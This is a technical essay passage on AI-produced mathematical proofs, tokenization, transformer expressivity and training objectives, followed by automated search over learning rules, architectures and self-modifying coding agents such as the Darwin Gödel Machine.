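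About 42 percent of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. For the others, readers had to rely on the written argument, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of these could have problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

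Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what the paper claims. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release. The concern has some basis. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version is still a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

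On 26 October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a consistent mathematical object. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists checked that the formal statement corresponded to the problem and accepted the result on 10 November. The Lean proof has about a million lines. The committee said it did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page ordinary-language version, which OpenAI had not released.

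### New results and new concepts

A new result is a statement that nobody had proved before, while a new concept is a definition that people can use in other statements and proofs. For example, seven of Epoch's 68 conjectures concern *Sidon sets*, which are sets of whole numbers where no two pairs have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 5, 11}. We could restate all seven without the name, so the name adds nothing to the expressive span, but mathematicians have found the concept useful in many problems. A model that resolves one of these conjectures has produced a new result about an existing concept.

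Mathematicians did not adopt a definition introduced by an AI system in any of the results described above. In the closest case, they built on a construction. AlphaEvolve constructed a Nikodym set in three dimensions from complicated surfaces, and the researchers simplified it by hand and added ideas from probability to get a better construction, which Tao developed in a separate paper. The October papers have also had little time to influence anyone.

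Sceptics can argue that proofs in existing terms show that a system can use a vocabulary, but not that it can extend it. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s, which suggests that the main obstacle was effort rather than a missing concept.

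The usual reply is that most human mathematics also uses existing terms. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known ideas, and that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. If a result had to introduce a lasting definition to count as original, most published papers would not qualify.

This is a good defence of the results, but it doesn't show that the systems can form useful concepts. Mathematicians also decide what to define and which questions to ask, and the tests so far have mostly supplied the definitions and questions. Adamczewski and Bloom say their benchmark measures only the ability to solve problems, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds discovering the right lemma much harder than proving it. Rewarding a system only for settling statements that someone else wrote does little to encourage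 it to invent lasting concepts.

The claim that the proofs contain no new vocabulary may also be wrong. A million-line Lean proof almost certainly includes many definitions of its own, but they may be useful only within that proof, as most of LEGO-Prover's lemmas seem to have been. Researchers could count how often later proofs of different theorems use definitions from AI-written proofs, and compare this with the count for definitions of the same age from human-written proofs.

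## What stays fixed in a language model: tokenizer, architecture and objective

A language model's developers choose its tokenizer, architecture and objective before training. The model can define new terms while it writes a proof, but nothing it writes changes these three parts. The tokenizer divides text into tokens. The architecture determines how much computation each token gets. The objective, which in pretraining is to predict the next token, determines which features are worth learning. Reinforcement learning replaces this objective with another that developers also choose.

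### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most language models use *byte-pair encoding*, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation networks at the time typically had a list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce any word outside it.

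The algorithm starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair into a new token. Sennrich and colleagues use a small dictionary in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. If we leave out their marker for the end of a word, the first four merges are:

| Pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|
| e + s | 9 | es |
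| es + t | 9 | est |
| l + o | 7 | lo |
| lo + w | 7 | low |

The tokenizer divides a new word by applying the same merges in the same order. The dictionary doesn't contain "lowest", so the tokenizer splits it into "low" and "est", two tokens that appeared in other words during the model's training.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is a simple kind of library learning. Each merge adds a token for a frequent pattern, and later merges can build on earlier ones, so the process has closure. But merging ends before the language model's training begins, and the model cannot revise the result, as *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) points out. A model used for months to work on a new branch of mathematics still has no single token for a phrase that appears in all its proofs.

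Longer tokens save much computation. Computers store text as *bytes*, one for each ordinary English letter. According to *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), the Llama 3 tokenizer has 128,000 tokens and averages about 4.57 bytes per token on English text. A model that compares every position with every other would need about 21 times as many comparisons to read the same text byte by byte. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) adds that a token is often a word or a meaningful part of one, while a single byte means very little.

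A tokenizer can also make some text impossible for a model to write. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the tokenizer of Google's T5 models cannot represent curly brackets, which many programming languages require. Developers can avoid this problem by including all 256 possible bytes as tokens, so that the model can write any string, one byte at a time if necessary. Two such tokenizers can represent the same strings, but each makes different things easy to learn.

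### Spelling and arithmetic

A language model receives each token as a number that contains no information about its spelling. Boman (2026) proves in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that a model can still count letters. A letter's count in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens. If the tokenizer divides "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", for example, the number of r's is 1 + 2 = 3. Since there are finitely many tokens, a model could memorise the counts for all of them.

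For 128,000 tokens and 26 letters, that would be about 3.3 million counts. Models learn much of this information, perhaps because related words divide into tokens in different ways. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), Llama 3 with 8 billion weights spelled 94 percent of its tokens perfectly, while Amber, a model of similar size, spelled 59 percent perfectly. All the models got the first letter right more than 94 percent of the time but did worse on later letters.

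*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on strings of 4 to 10 characters. On average, the models were right 77 percent of the time when they counted a given letter, 44 percent when they located its first occurrence and 32 percent when they located its last. Counting accuracy was barely correlated with the number of tokens in the string (−0.05 on average) and more strongly correlated with how often the letter occurred (−0.31). But the models were less accurate at locating a letter's first occurrence when it was inside a long token (−0.23). The tokenizer therefore seems to explain errors about position better than it explains the well-known errors in counting. These are only correlations, however, and all seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

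*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that models did consistently better on standard benchmarks when they received information about a token's letters along with the token. Most of these benchmarks have no obvious connection with spelling.

The tokenizer can have an even larger effect on arithmetic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every number of up to three digits, and their tokenizer grouped the digits of longer numbers from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, gave the models sums of two numbers with seven to nine digits, and used commas to make the tokenizer group the digits from the right instead:

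| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Answer | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |
| GPT-3.5 accuracy | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 accuracy | 84.4% | 98.9% |

When the digits are grouped from the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it, plus any carry. When they are grouped from the left, the groups line up only if the answer is as long as the longer number. When the answer was longer than both numbers, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25 percent of the sums right. In nearly all of its wrong answers to these sums, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. Other separators worked about as well as commas, but extra tokens that didn't change the grouping didn't help.

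GPT-3.5 could overcome this problem after seeing examples in which the numbers were first rewritten with commas. It then added the commas itself and scored nearly as well as when the input already contained them. The model could therefore carry out the correct procedure, but the usual grouping made it harder to find. Some developers have since changed their tokenizers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse's result as the reason for grouping digits from the right.

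Most comparisons between tokenizers also involve different models and data, so Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that had about a billion weights each and differed only in their tokenizers. They tested the models on questions with typing errors, unusual characters and other changes that people can usually read past. Accuracy fell by 17 to 27 percent on average, depending on the tokenizer. The most robust tokenizer had only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English, although its model did worse on the unaltered questions.

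Making the model larger helped only a little. The average fall with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer was 26 percent for models with 300 million and 1 billion weights, and 22 percent for one with 7 billion. These tests used simple multiple-choice questions, so they show how much the tokenizer affects robustness but not whether it limits harder reasoning.

### Models that divide text for themselves

*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed vocabulary with "patches", groups of bytes of varying length. A small separate model predicts each byte, and a new patch begins wherever its prediction is uncertain. For example, the first letter of the answer to "Who composed the Magic Flute?" is hard to predict, but after "M" the rest of "Mozart" is easy. The main network runs once per patch, so it uses more of its computation on the parts of the text that are hard to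 predict.

Pagnoni and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion weights. The models performed as well as Llama 3 models trained with the same amount of computation, and they could generate text using up to 50 percent less computation, with slightly lower scores.

H-Net goes further by learning where to divide the text as part of its ordinary training. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, explain that its first layers turn each byte into a list of numbers that reflects the context. H-Net then measures the similarity s between neighbouring lists, on a scale from −1 to 1, and calculates

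p = (1 − s)/2.

H-Net starts a new chunk when p is at least 0.5. This yes-or-no choice is hard to train by small adjustments, so H-Net blends a chunk with earlier ones when the boundary is uncertain. A small change in p then makes a small change in the output, which lets training improve the boundaries.

With equal data and computation, H-Net outperformed a model that used byte-pair encoding. A version that grouped its chunks into larger chunks matched a tokenized model twice its size. The advantage was larger where ordinary tokenizers work less well, and on one Chinese test H-Net scored 66.3 compared with the tokenized model's 59.9. H-Net learns much of its own vocabulary, but its designers still choose the number of levels and a target for how much each level shortens the text. The rule for dividing text also stops changing when training ends.

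*Bolmo* (2025) describes existing tokenized models that were converted to work on bytes. At 1 and 7 billion weights, the converted models equalled or surpassed the best tokenized models. The paper also found that an earlier comparison had overestimated the computation used by its tokenized model by up to about 25 percent, because it had counted looking up a token in a table as a large multiplication.

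*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* found a different problem in a test of models with 350 million weights. It measured the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. On computer code, a tokenized model needed 0.600 bits per byte and clearly beat a byte model when both were tested on the same passages. When the tokenized model was tested on passages longer than those it had trained on, it needed 0.843 and appeared to do worse than the byte model.

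*Byte Language Models* (2026) suggests that bytes can help partly because a byte model can take several steps over a difficult stretch of text that a tokenized model has to handle in one. In the paper's model with a billion weights, 57 percent of bytes took less than 0.1 bits each to encode, while about 7 percent took more than 4. Some of a byte model's advantage may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from better units.

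### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. In each layer of a transformer, every position gathers information from earlier positions, and all positions update at the same time. This makes training fast, but the number of layers stays the same however long the input is, so a single pass through the network can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps.

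Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a long list of instructions rearranges them. Each instruction is one of the 120 possible *permutations* of five cups. Counting how often an instruction occurs is easy to do in parallel, because order doesn't matter. But the final arrangement depends on order. If we start with A, B, C and swap the first two cups and then the second and third, we get B, C, A. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B.

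Some of this work can still happen in parallel. A network could combine each pair of neighbouring instructions into a single permutation, reducing 1,024 instructions to 512, then 256, until one remains after ten rounds. Each doubling of the list adds one round. Combining more instructions at once would take fewer rounds, but a table of all the results would need about 1.7 million entries for three instructions and 207 million for four.

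In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a shallow circuit of *threshold gates* can compute whatever a transformer computes in one pass. Each gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow in proportion to a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square, but the longest path through the circuit must stay the same length. The problems such circuits can solve make up a class called TC⁰.

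The proof assumes *logarithmic precision*, meaning the number of bits in each internal value grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. The base-2 logarithm of a million, for example, is about 20. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far greater precision than any practical system uses.

The conclusion that a transformer can't solve the cup problem in one pass also depends on an unproved assumption. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and whose circuits can become slightly deeper as the input grows. If any problem in NC¹ is outside TC⁰, then so is composing these permutations, and no single transformer can do it in one pass for lists of every length. Most experts believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

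Merrill and Sabharwal make a similar conditional claim about *polynomial-time* problems, which a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If some of these problems need more than a logarithmic amount of memory, transformers cannot solve all of them in one pass.

This would be a real but narrow limit on what a transformer can express. For any fixed list length, a large enough network can give the right answer. With four cups or fewer, the problem is within TC⁰. Boman also warns that such results depend heavily on their assumptions, and reports that Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved one type of transformer with unlimited precision to be universal.

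### How written steps enlarge the span

The limit applies to a single pass, but a language model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and each pass can read everything written so far. In the cup problem, the model can write down the arrangement after each instruction. The next pass then only has to apply one instruction to the latest arrangement, which takes a fixed number of layers. The model can therefore follow a thousand instructions by writing about a thousand arrangements, without needing more layers.

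In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal published a study of how much this helps. Boman summarises their result as an increase in expressive power that depends on how many intermediate tokens the model writes. With logarithmic precision, a transformer's span grows as follows:

| Before the answer | What the transformer can express |
|---|---|
| No intermediate tokens | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Polynomially many blank tokens | All of TC⁰, but nothing outside it |
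| Written steps in proportion to the input | Composition of permutations, among other problems |
| Polynomially many written steps | All polynomial-time problems |

The last row follows from treating any polynomial-time computation as a polynomial number of steps by a Turing machine, a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A transformer can simulate each step by writing one token that records the symbol written, the direction of movement and the machine's new state. To find the next symbol the machine will read, the transformer looks back to the machine's last visit to that place on the tape. An ordinary computer can carry out each of the transformer's passes in polynomial time, so polynomially many passes can solve only polynomial-time problems.

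Tokens have to record results to carry them from one pass to the next. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that adding blank tokens to the input lets a transformer compute everything in TC⁰. The blank tokens give the transformer more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they don't record results for the next pass to use.

With no limit on the number of written steps, the system can become universal. Boman reports that Dale Schuurmans and colleagues proved this for a language model that reads only a limited stretch of text at a time but can keep writing indefinitely. The length of the program and the difficulty of finding it are then what matter, as with any universal language.

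A model that learns through reinforcement learning to write longer solutions may therefore solve problems that no choice of weights would let it solve in one pass. But the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Longer solutions are also more likely to contain errors. If a model applies each instruction correctly 99.9 percent of the time, it has about a 37 percent chance of applying a thousand of them without a mistake.

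### What next-token prediction rewards

During pretraining, the loss at each position is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a sentence begins with "The key" or "The keys", equally often, and the model has to predict "is" or "are" several words later. A model that doesn't track whether the subject is plural can do no better than give each verb 50 percent, for a loss of 1 bit. A model that tracks it and gives the right verb 99 percent has a loss of about 0.01 bits. Training therefore favors a feature for plural subjects, because it lowers the loss by almost 1 bit on each such prediction.

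A network could also track whether the text so far contains an even number of e's. A short program can compute this, but the answer almost never helps to predict the next word, so training does little to develop the feature. If many documents ended with a sentence that gave the answer, the feature would become useful. A feature's usefulness therefore depends on both the objective and the data.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, tested this with small transformers that added three-digit numbers. They reversed the digits, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875, and a model could work out each digit of the answer without knowing the later ones. Some models wrote the answer as three tokens, one per digit, and others as a single token.

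The researchers then used probes to check which digits of the answer they could read from a model's internal state just before it started to write. In the models that wrote one digit at a time, only the first digit was readable, and probe accuracy on the other two stayed near the 10 percent expected by chance. In the models that wrote the whole answer as a single token, all three digits were readable by the last layer. All the models trained on the same sums, but they developed different features because the loss at that point required only the first digit in one case and all three in the other.

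This pattern depended on the format of the answer, regardless of whether the numbers in the question came as digits or as single tokens. But the format of the question did affect accuracy. The best models with single-token answers got 98.9 percent of sums right when the numbers in the question came as separate digits, and 85.3 percent when each number came as a single token.

A model sometimes needs a later digit to get the current one right. In 358 + 247 = 605, written in the usual order, the first digit is 6 rather than 5 because the later digits produce a carry. When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in this order, the second digit was readable 29 percent of the time in models that received separate digits, compared with 11 percent in the reversed order. In models that received whole numbers, it was readable 69 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent. The loss still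 covered only the next digit, so the models had learned something about the second digit because it helped them predict the first.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) identifies two other ways models acquire features that don't help predict the next token. The model may prepare information it will need for later tokens, or it may compute a feature at one position because the same weights are useful at another. Next-token prediction can therefore train a model to prepare for later tokens, but it doesn't directly reward features that never improve any prediction.

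### Whether different networks learn the same features

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one is trained on images and another on text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises their explanation, which is that images and text are different views of the same reality, so good models of either converge on its structure.

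To test this, researchers can give photographs to one model and their captions to another, then list each item's nearest neighbours in each model's internal representation. If four of the ten photographs nearest to a picture of a cat have captions among the ten nearest to the cat picture's caption, the overlap for that item is 40 percent. Huh and colleagues reported that such overlap increased as models became more capable.

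Fabian Gröger and colleagues questioned these scores in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, while two 30-layer networks give 900, so larger networks are more likely to score well by chance. Gröger and colleagues estimated this effect by repeatedly shuffling the items so that they no longer matched.

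*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this correction, larger models still agreed more about which items were neighbours. But they did not agree more about how far apart those neighbours were, and the trend largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the items.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that Gröger and colleagues' correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the overall trend, and conclude that the question of global convergence is still open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but acknowledges that researchers don't agree on what the representations converge to.

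*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) proposes that the networks agree because they converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produced their data. This is a more modest claim than that they found the one correct set of concepts, which even strong agreement would not show. People also choose what to photograph and write about, so two models may agree because both learned from human choices.

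If this modest version is right, the choice of data affects which concepts a network forms more than the choice of architecture does. Automated redesign of the architecture might then make learning more efficient without leading to very different concepts, which would require new data or a new objective. The addition experiment supports the claim about the objective, since models with the same architecture, trained on the same sums, learned different features when the form of the answer changed. But neighbour overlap can't establish the claim about architecture, because two networks may group the same items together and still differ in what they can compute from them.

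## Systems that search for learning rules, architectures and agent code

Developers normally choose a network's architecture, its learning rule and the program around it, but they can leave each of these choices to a search. EURISKO did something similar when it divided its own slots. However, people still have to supply the vocabulary in which the search writes its candidates.

### Learning algorithms from school mathematics

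In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched for complete learning algorithms and tried to supply the search with as little as possible. They used 65 operations from school mathematics below the level of calculus, covering arithmetic, trigonometry, and operations on vectors and matrices. None of the operations computes derivatives, which standard methods use to train neural networks.

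Each candidate has three parts. Setup fills a small memory with starting values. Predict reads an example and writes a prediction. Learn then reads the correct answer and can change the memory. A fixed loop runs Predict and Learn on each training example, then runs Predict alone on new examples and scores those predictions.

The search starts with a population of empty programs. In each cycle, it picks ten programs at random, copies the best one, usually makes a random change to the copy, and deletes the oldest program in the population. A change can add or remove an instruction, alter one of an instruction's inputs, or randomise a whole part of the program.

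In one experiment, the correct answers came from small networks with random weights. When the search had to match only one network, it found a program with that network's weights written into it. When a single program had to match many networks, fixed weights no longer worked, and the search found a program that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard method. The rediscovered version was slightly inexact because it adjusted the second layer according to whether each unit was on, while the exact method also uses how strongly it was on.

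The researchers made this discovery easier by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs and by setting the number of instructions to match a known solution.

They dropped these restrictions in a larger experiment, where the task was to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny photographs. Runs usually took five days on 10,000 processor cores, equivalent to about 137 years on one core. At the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 candidates per second per core, such a run would go through 9 to 43 trillion candidates.

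In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer network on tasks held back from the search. After the researchers tuned the constants in both, the best algorithm classified 84.06 percent of the final test images correctly, compared with 82.22 percent for the hand-designed network. It used several known techniques, such as adding noise to the input and rescaling each adjustment to a standard size.

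The phrase "school mathematics" understates how much of the answer the vocabulary contained. Each unit in the rediscovered network outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The derivative of this function is a step from 0 to 1, and the vocabulary included a step function, so the search had the derivative it needed but still had to find where to use it. The program layout also built in learning from corrected examples, one at a time.

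This layout ruled out some algorithms. Real and colleagues note that processing several examples together would require loops or larger data structures. Without loops or function calls, the search also has to discover each layer of a deep network separately. A system like DreamCoder could name the code for one layer and reuse it.

### When random search is hard to beat

In AutoML-Zero, only about one in 10 million candidates from random search was acceptable, even when the task was to fit a simple linear formula with a restricted set of operations. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this problem, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

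Architecture search usually gives the program a much better starting point. People supply a set of standard layers, and the program searches for a good way to arrange them. Often it designs only one block, which the researchers then stack in a fixed way.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested random search on a language task and an image task, and stopped training unpromising designs early to save computation. This simple method did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method at the time.

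A well-designed menu of primitives can explain this. If one arrangement in 100 is nearly as good as the best, 300 random attempts have a 95 percent chance of finding one, and a more sophisticated search can improve the result only slightly. If only one in a trillion is that good, random search has almost no practical chance of finding one.

Specifying one candidate out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits, while specifying one out of a trillion takes about 40. The designers of a good menu have already supplied some of the bits needed to specify a good architecture, so the search has fewer left to find. An impressive architecture is therefore weak evidence for a search method unless random choices from the same menu do much worse.

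### Architectures written by language models

A language model can write an architecture directly as code, so it doesn't need a list of layers to choose from. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to linear attention in a system called ASI-Arch. Linear attention keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every position with every earlier one, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square.

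In each round, a language model used descriptions of earlier designs to write a new one. The system trained a small version with 20 million weights and scored it on its training error, its test results and another language model's rating of the design. Of 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, an existing linear-attention model, and passed the first stage. The researchers tested about 150 of these at 340 million weights, counted 105 as better than the existing designs, and trained five at 1.3 billion weights.

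The table shows how many points the largest models gained over DeltaNet. Eight of the tests had guided the search, and six were new.

| Model | Tests used in the search | New tests | All 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2, designed by people | +0.71 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.97 |
| Average of five ASI-Arch designs | +0.77 | +0.29 | +0.56 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that their best design gained nearly three times as much as Mamba2 overall. But its gain on the new tests was only a sixth of its gain on the tests used in the search, which suggests that the search partly selected designs that happened to suit the search tests. The gain on the new tests is also very small. One of them has 120 questions, so two more correct answers on it would add about 0.28 points to the six-test average.

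About three quarters of the designs passed the first stage, so small improvements on DeltaNet seem to be common in the code that a language model writes. The equivalent of random search would be for the same model to write 1,773 designs without seeing earlier results. If many of these did equally well, the success would be due mostly to the model's existing knowledge.

People supplied much of that knowledge directly. ASI-Arch could look up about 150 notes from about 100 research papers. The researchers used a language model to trace the source of each design idea, and it attributed 51.7 percent to these notes and the rest to earlier experiments or ASI-Arch's own invention. Among the 105 successful designs, the notes' share was 48.6 percent. These proportions are only as reliable as the model's attributions, but they suggest that the search relied largely on existing concepts.

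The same is true of two systems from 2026. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) also started with about 150 notes from 100 papers and reported nearly three times Mamba2's gain. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a search that evaluated only 63 candidates. Its best design adds a second running summary to GDN2, an existing model. When the model makes a wrong prediction, it updates the new summary first and uses the original one to correct the remaining error. The paper reports that the second summary still helped at about 1.3 billion weights.

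### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

An update rule determines how an agent changes after it receives a reward. Most rules rely on concepts that people defined, such as a *value function*, which predicts future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a program could discover alternatives to such concepts.

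*DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind project published in *Nature*, lets agents make extra predictions with no predefined meaning. A second neural network, the *meta-network*, takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent's predictions and behaviour should change. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the changes it specifies are useless at first.

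Many agents learn from this advice at once, each in its own game. The researchers then calculate how a small change to each of the meta-network's weights would have affected the agents' performance, and adjust the weights accordingly. After many rounds, the advice becomes an effective learning rule.

Some of the extra predictions acquired a meaning during this process. For example, they identified upcoming large rewards or how uncertain the agent would be about its future actions. These features emerged because they were useful, as the generation unit in the family-tree network did, but unlike that unit they became part of the learning rule.

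The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. The researchers then used it, unchanged, to train new agents on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games it had not learned from. A second version, Disco103, learned from all three collections. They tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were not used to develop either one. Oh and colleagues report that the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that more varied training games produced better rules.

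In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) independently tested Disco103 on six tasks and found that it did better than DQN, a well-known human-designed method, on only two. This suggests that the rule's advantage may depend on conditions like those in which it was developed. It doesn't contradict DeepMind's results, because Gaspard's agents were small, trained for a much shorter time and, in the Atari games, read the game's memory instead of its images.

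People still chose the games, the rewards, the form of the agents' networks, and what the meta-network could read and control. They also designed the method that trains the meta-network. DiscoRL doesn't use its discovered rule to improve this method, so it lacks closure at that level.

Gaspard replaced one of these human contributions, the training games, with 16 games whose rules came from random neural networks. The resulting learning rule did better than an untrained one on all 26 games tested, but worse than DQN on the six designed by people. Gaspard used far less computation than DeepMind and ran discovery only once. The results show that a useful learning rule can develop without human-designed games, though not yet a competitive one.

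### An agent that rewrites its own program

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that rewrites this program while the model stays the same. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks.

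It starts with one agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent reads records of its own attempts at the tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds this feature to its own code, creating a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and archives it if it can still edit code.

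Over 80 rounds, the agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. OpenAI and Epoch AI have since judged this benchmark flawed, so the scores are a poor measure of absolute ability. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

Each run measured progress on only part of its benchmark. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search and 30.7 percent on the full set. The SWE-bench result comes from a similar subset and may also be too high.

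The agent made ordinary improvements to its tools and procedures. It learned to view particular lines instead of whole files, replace short passages, and make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The agent can use these improvements on every later task, whereas a stored skill helps only if the agent retrieves it.

The changes also helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with the original program and 59.5 percent with the improved one. Its weights were the same both times, so the original program had prevented it from using abilities it already had.

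The system has closure over agent code, meaning that each new agent can modify its own code. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications instead, progress tapered off quickly. Progress was also slower when the system kept only the latest working agent, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

Python is a universal language, so the agent's program could express any computation from the start. In practice, the system was limited by the abilities of the model that proposed every change, as the researchers acknowledge. It was also limited by the rules for choosing and archiving agents, which the researchers kept fixed.

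Other systems relax some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which succeeds the Darwin Gödel Machine and guides its search by looking at families of related agents.

### Models that help build their successors

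A language model cannot replace its own tokenizer, architecture, objective or training data while it works, but its successor can have different ones. If the current model proposes these changes, the parts that were fixed for one generation can change in the next.

Models already do some of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic measured this itself, and people supervised the work. The figure doesn't measure whether Claude chose any new primitives for its successor, because a model can lead a lot of research without changing a tokenizer or an architecture.

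People can also limit the speed of the loop. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the main constraint at Anthropic. If writing code and reviewing it each take half of a project's time, making the writing ten times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster.

The computation needed to test new designs is harder to avoid. ASI-Arch could run 1,773 trials because each trained a model with only 20 million weights on a billion tokens. Measured roughly by multiplying weights by tokens, training a model with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens takes nearly 1,000 times as much computation, and the largest language models take far more again. Developers therefore have to choose most changes using small models, and may discard an architecture whose advantages appear only at full size.
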